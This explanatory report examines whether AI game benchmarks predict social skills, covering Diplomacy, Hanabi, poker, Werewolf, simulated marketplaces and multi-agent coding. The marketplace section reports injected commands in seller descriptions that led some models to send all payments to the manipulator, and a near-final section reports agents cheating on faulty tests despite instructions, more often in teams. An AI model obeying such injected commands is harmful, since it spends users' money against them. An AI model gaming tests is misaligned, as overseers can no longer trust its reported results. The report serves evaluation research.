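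The fully trained DipLLM scored 23.0 percent in a mixed group of Diplomacy programs, ahead of Cicero without its search, which scored 20.8 percent. Cicero was limited in this comparison because it normally searches before it moves, and the games had no messages. DipLLM also won more than its share of games against Cicero with search, without searching itself. Xu and colleagues estimate that they used 1.5 percent as much training data as Cicero. However, DipLLM learned from ratings that a search had produced, so we can't tell from its success whether the model had lacked knowledge of good orders or the ability to look ahead.

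Training on games may also help with other tasks, as *MARSHAL* and the small Hanabi model suggest, but neither result shows that a model got better at dealing with other players.

### Which explanations the remedies support

In the Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld, the remedies most strongly support execution errors as the cause of poor play, because models did well once a program carried out the steps for them. Sokoban needs a different explanation, since a planner that made no such errors still gained little from R1's estimates. In Diplomacy without messages, the obstacles included the number of possible combinations of orders and a lack of training in which orders are good.

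In chess, Queen's results suggest poor judgement of positions and limited lookahead, but they come from a small model with little chess training. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays far better than the early version of Queen without any chess network, so its weaknesses may be different. Researchers could test this by giving a frontier model Leela's evaluation of each position but not its preferred move. If the model then played like a grandmaster, judgement would be the likely bottleneck, but if it still blundered, the problem would be how it chooses which moves to examine.

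None of these remedies tests why models negotiate badly, because DipLLM played without messages and Ataraxos cooperated only with copies of itself. Both could improve without learning whether to trust promises from unfamiliar players.

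## What game results say about social tasks

Developers sometimes present games as tests of how agents will deal with people. When Google DeepMind added Werewolf to Kaggle Game Arena, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the game tests "the same capabilities agents need to collaborate effectively with humans". That is a prediction about tasks outside the game, and the announcement offers no evidence for it.

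A Hanabi or Diplomacy score can predict how an agent negotiates or works in a team only if the game and the task require the same skill, the score mainly measures that skill, and the skill still leads to good behaviour when the partners, goals and rewards are different. A model that wins at Diplomacy by writing convincing lies has a real social skill, but that skill could make it a worse colleague.

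### What changes outside a game

| | In most games | In most social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | fixed, with a known score | often vague, and may change along the way |
| Asking | restricted by the rules, or met with a lie | often the easiest way to find out what someone wants |
| Rules | a program checks every move | the agent has to work out what it may do |
| Relationship | ends with the game | often continues |
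| Betrayal | can win the game | usually costs trust, and sometimes money |

A social task can be much easier than a game if the model can ask questions. A Hanabi player can't ask which card to play and has to work it out from hints, but an assistant booking a hotel can ask whether a longer walk is worth saving $60. A model that reads hints badly could therefore be a better assistant than one that reads them well, if it knows when to ask and the other guesses when it should have asked.

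Whether betrayal is worthwhile depends on how long the relationship is likely to last. Suppose a supplier gains $50 from each honest deal and could gain an extra $300 by cheating once, after which the customer leaves. If there is a 90 percent chance of another deal after each one, the supplier can expect nine more deals, worth $450, so cheating loses money on average. Betraying an ally near the end of a Diplomacy game can be good play because little future cooperation is left to lose, so it is weak evidence about how an agent would treat a regular customer.

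### Do the same models win at every game?

If skill at one game doesn't carry over to another, it is unlikely to carry over to a business meeting. In the February 2026 Game Arena tournaments, skill carried over only partly. Gemini 3 Pro led at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, which GPT-5.2 won. Among nine models that played both chess and poker, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

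Gemini's poker losses fit its habit of folding often. According to Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro voluntarily put money in the pot in 55 percent of its hands, while GPT-5.2 did so in 96 percent. When an opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, Gemini folded and gave up its compulsory bet 44 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for GPT-5.2. Folding this often loses money in two-player poker because each player has to make a compulsory bet in every hand.

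In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate other players at night. By day, the survivors talk and vote to eliminate someone. The other players include a seer, who can secretly check whether someone is a werewolf, and a doctor, who can protect a player. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used about 31,000 games to estimate how much each model helped or hurt its team in each role. The two Gemini 3 models helped in every role, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their teams when they played the seer. The researchers suggest that the latter two models had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion. Even a single social game therefore seems to require several skills.

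Google DeepMind runs Game Arena with Kaggle, which Google owns, and was testing its own models against competitors' models. There is little reason to suspect the scoring, because the results don't depend on anyone's opinion and a Google model did badly at poker. The choice of games and the design of the harness could more easily be biased.

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, extended the platform to ten games, with 39 models and 147,015 matches. They ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a strength γ so that γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ) best fits the share of matches model i wins against model j. They then converted the strengths to Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss, and weighted all ten games equally.

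Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, and GPT-6 Luna came last with 78. The harness also affected the ratings. After a harness update, Claude Opus 4.6's rating rose by 101 points, almost a third of the gap between first and last place, while the ratings of models that kept their old results changed by less than 30 points.

Plomecka and colleagues don't report how well the rankings in board games and social games agree, but readers can calculate this from the ratings for each game. In Word Association, a game like Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which words on the table it refers to. In Bargaining, two players divide books, hats and basketballs, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other.

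| Rank correlation | Chess | Word Association | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Association | 0.79 | – | – |
| Bargaining | 0.62 | 0.70 | – |
| Two-player poker | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Model rankings in board games and social games mostly agree, except in poker. The social-game rankings don't agree with one another more closely than with the chess ranking, as they should if models had a separate social skill. For example, the chess ranking predicts the Word Association ranking at least as well as the Bargaining ranking does. The simplest explanation is that generally capable models do better at most games. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* fits this explanation. It reports that skills estimated from about 38,000 matches in 30 games can also help predict how well models solve mathematical problems.

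Poker's low correlation with chess comes largely from two models. Among the 28 models that played poker, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fourth and fifth at chess but last and second to last at poker. Without them, the correlation rises from 0.34 to 0.58. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash came fifth at poker, so not every Gemini model is weak at it.

### Skill profiles

A single overall rating can hide large differences between a model's skills. To describe these differences, Plomecka and colleagues had 15 AI researchers rate how much each game requires each of six skills, on a scale from 0 to 5. Chess got 4.9 for planning and 0.7 for social reasoning, while Bargaining got 2.1 and 4.1. A model's profile shows its average result for each skill, with more weight given to games rated as requiring more of that skill.

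Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in the first round of results, 247 and 243, but they did well at different games. In their direct matches at checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, Opus won 54, drew one and lost 13. Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker matches. In Bargaining, Sol won eight games, Opus won two, and 12 were draws. The Bargaining result could easily be luck, but the poker result probably isn't.

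Each model may have done better in some games partly because it put more effort into them, and a different setting or prompt could change that. Opus wrote about two to three times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the four board games it won, and Sol wrote about twice as much as Opus in poker and Bargaining. At chess, where Sol won every game, they wrote about the same amount. These results therefore don't establish that Opus is better at planning and Sol is better at negotiating.

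The profiles are also not evidence that the six skills exist, because the profiles are derived from the same match results they are meant to explain. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest or nearly the highest score on all six skills, including spatial reasoning, but it came last of 39 at Dots and Boxes, one of the most spatial games. It wrote more than twice as much per turn in that game as any other model, so its poor result may have a technical cause.

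Another problem with using the Bargaining ranking to measure negotiation is that it reduces every game to a win, a draw or a loss. The win probably goes to the player who gained more. If so, a deal worth 9 points to one player and 8 to the other counts as a loss for the second, while no deal, which gives both players nothing, counts as a draw. A person would nearly always prefer an agent that gets the 8 points.

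### Buying and selling for people

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested a task closer to everyday use. They built a simulated market in which 100 agents bought meals or building services for customers, and 300 agents sold them for businesses. All the customers and businesses were invented. A buying agent searched for businesses, wrote to some of them, received offers and paid for one. The customer's benefit was

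value of the order × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If an order is worth $30, buying the right meal for $14 gains the customer $16, while buying one with a missing dish loses $14.

When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Agents did worse with an ordinary word-matching search. Raising the number of results from 3 to 100 also reduced the total benefit, by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better.

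Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many the search returned. They also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues warn that this would reward businesses for answering quickly instead of offering better value. But their test of search position used three identical businesses. If this test did too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer, and the result would show that agents don't wait to compare offers, but not that they would turn down a clearly better one.

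Most games don't test whether an agent knows when to stop looking for better offers, because the rules decide whose turn it is and which options are available. An agent could bargain well over a single offer and still buy badly because it never asked for a second one.

In both the market and Diplomacy, some models treated a rival's text as an instruction, although the models and tasks differed. Some businesses in the market put false awards, invented reviews or commands to the buying agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for them, but commands often caused GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send all their payments to the manipulative business. In Diplomacy, a fake administrator's command worked on Mistral Small in much the same way.

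In a newer experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed each employee, and the employees later exchanged the goods their agents had agreed to trade. The interviews gave the agents a chance to learn what people wanted, a step that games leave out. But the participants were volunteers from the same company, so they had more reason than strangers to trust each other and the agents.

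### Sharing a programming task

Programmers working on the same code share a goal, as Hanabi players do, but can talk freely. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on 12 real software libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the code, without seeing its partner's copy or instructions. The agents could message each other at any time. A program then merged their changes, and the pair succeeded only if both features passed their tests.

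Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, about half as often as a single agent that had to write both features. A single agent has a natural advantage because it can see all the code and knows its own plans. Khatua and colleagues note that human teams usually gain from extra members, but the experiment covered only language models, so how well two people would do under the same isolation is unknown.

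Letting agents message each other significantly reduced the number of conflicts between their edits for most models, but it did not significantly raise the success rate of any of the five models tested. Agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents often agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but still failed because they never discussed which values to use.

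A plan in the first message was the best predictor of avoiding a conflict. Edits conflicted in 29 percent of cases with such a plan and in 52 percent without one. Successful agents also mentioned specific line numbers and files more often. Some of this may be because agents that understand a task better can describe it more precisely, but the benefit of early planning appeared at nearly every level of difficulty.

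Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out what went wrong:

- In 42 percent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner were not carrying it out.
- In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26 percent, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, for example because one ignored a direct question.

The most common failure resembles one in Hanabi, where a model can correctly state what its partner means and then play a different card. Neither programmer gained anything by breaking its promises, so models evidently break promises without a strategic reason. This makes it more plausible that many of the broken promises of support in Diplomacy were also mistakes.

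These similarities suggest where to look for problems, but they don't show that a Hanabi score predicts success in CooperBench. Testing that would require running the same models on both, and no published comparison of this kind seems to exist.

### Role-played conversations

Other tests try to capture the open-ended goals of ordinary social life. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) had agents play characters with their own social goals in invented situations. The situations include negotiation, collaboration and competition, according to *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a later study that uses the same environment. GPT-4 and human raters scored each conversation on seven criteria, such as whether a character reached its goal, kept its secrets and preserved the relationship.

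These tests cover things that games leave out, but they lose the main advantage of games, a result that nobody has to judge. This weakness matters more once developers train on the scores. *SOTOPIA-π* studies how to use GPT-4's ratings as a training signal, and a model trained this way could learn what GPT-4 likes instead of how to treat people well. Its developers therefore also collected human ratings. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) notes that several other training methods had been tested only on SOTOPIA and its harder version, so it's unclear whether their gains carry over to other social tasks.

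*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) has the same characters meet repeatedly. Agents with a simple memory got worse at reaching their goals over successive meetings, while people did well throughout. A single conversation, or one game against strangers, would not show this decline. The result needs repeating with newer models, because the agents date from 2025 or earlier and models have since become better at learning from repeated play in *Earthborne Rangers*.

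### When more agents help

In an experiment with 46 CooperBench programming tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is inevitable if each agent adds another feature that has to work. If the features succeed or fail independently, the two-agent result implies that each feature works about 83 percent of the time, which predicts success rates of 57 percent for three agents and 47 percent for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder, though 46 tasks is a small sample.

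More agents should help when they can all attempt the same problem and a program can recognise a correct answer. The group then needs only one successful attempt, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

where q is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Even if q is only one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success. A large group can therefore do well at such a problem even if its members coordinate badly. In CooperBench, one agent's mistake is enough to make the whole group fail.

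Agents may also reach a result by breaking the rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, while 33 percent cheated in the first round when working in teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work.

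Vaid traced that first increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Teamwork had little to do with the first increase, because the shared record was still empty. From the second round on, the record showed which teammates' code had been accepted, so a successful cheat could also set an example for the others.

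Game scores would not reveal this kind of rule-breaking. Chess and Hanabi programs block illegal moves, so an agent has no successful cheating by a teammate to copy. A high team score therefore can't show whether an agent would follow rules that no program enforces.

### Which predictions the evidence supports

Results from many games roughly predict how well a model will do in other games with social elements. A model far ahead at chess, checkers and Word Association will probably also do fairly well at Bargaining. The prediction is much less useful for comparing two models with similar overall ratings, such as Opus 5 and Sol. Even a strong model can have a serious weakness in one game, as the poker results show.

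Games can also reveal specific failures to look for elsewhere. If a model obeys a rival's commands in Diplomacy, a developer should check whether it also obeys commands in a seller's description. But a model that passes the game test still needs the second check, since it could encounter new forms of manipulation outside the game.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a higher Hanabi or Diplomacy score predicts better teamwork or negotiation outside games. Training on Hanabi helped a small model in another cooperative game, but the model may not have improved by working better with partners. There is even less evidence about how models deal with customers, colleagues or friends, because most of these studies had models deal only with other models.

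A useful test would measure about 30 models' Hanabi scores with unfamiliar partners and their success rates on CooperBench tasks, both alone and in pairs. If models with higher Hanabi scores did better in pairs than others with the same solo success rate, Hanabi would probably be measuring a skill that teamwork needs. If Hanabi scores stopped predicting success in pairs after controlling for solo success, they would mostly reflect general ability, which a programming or mathematics test could measure more easily.
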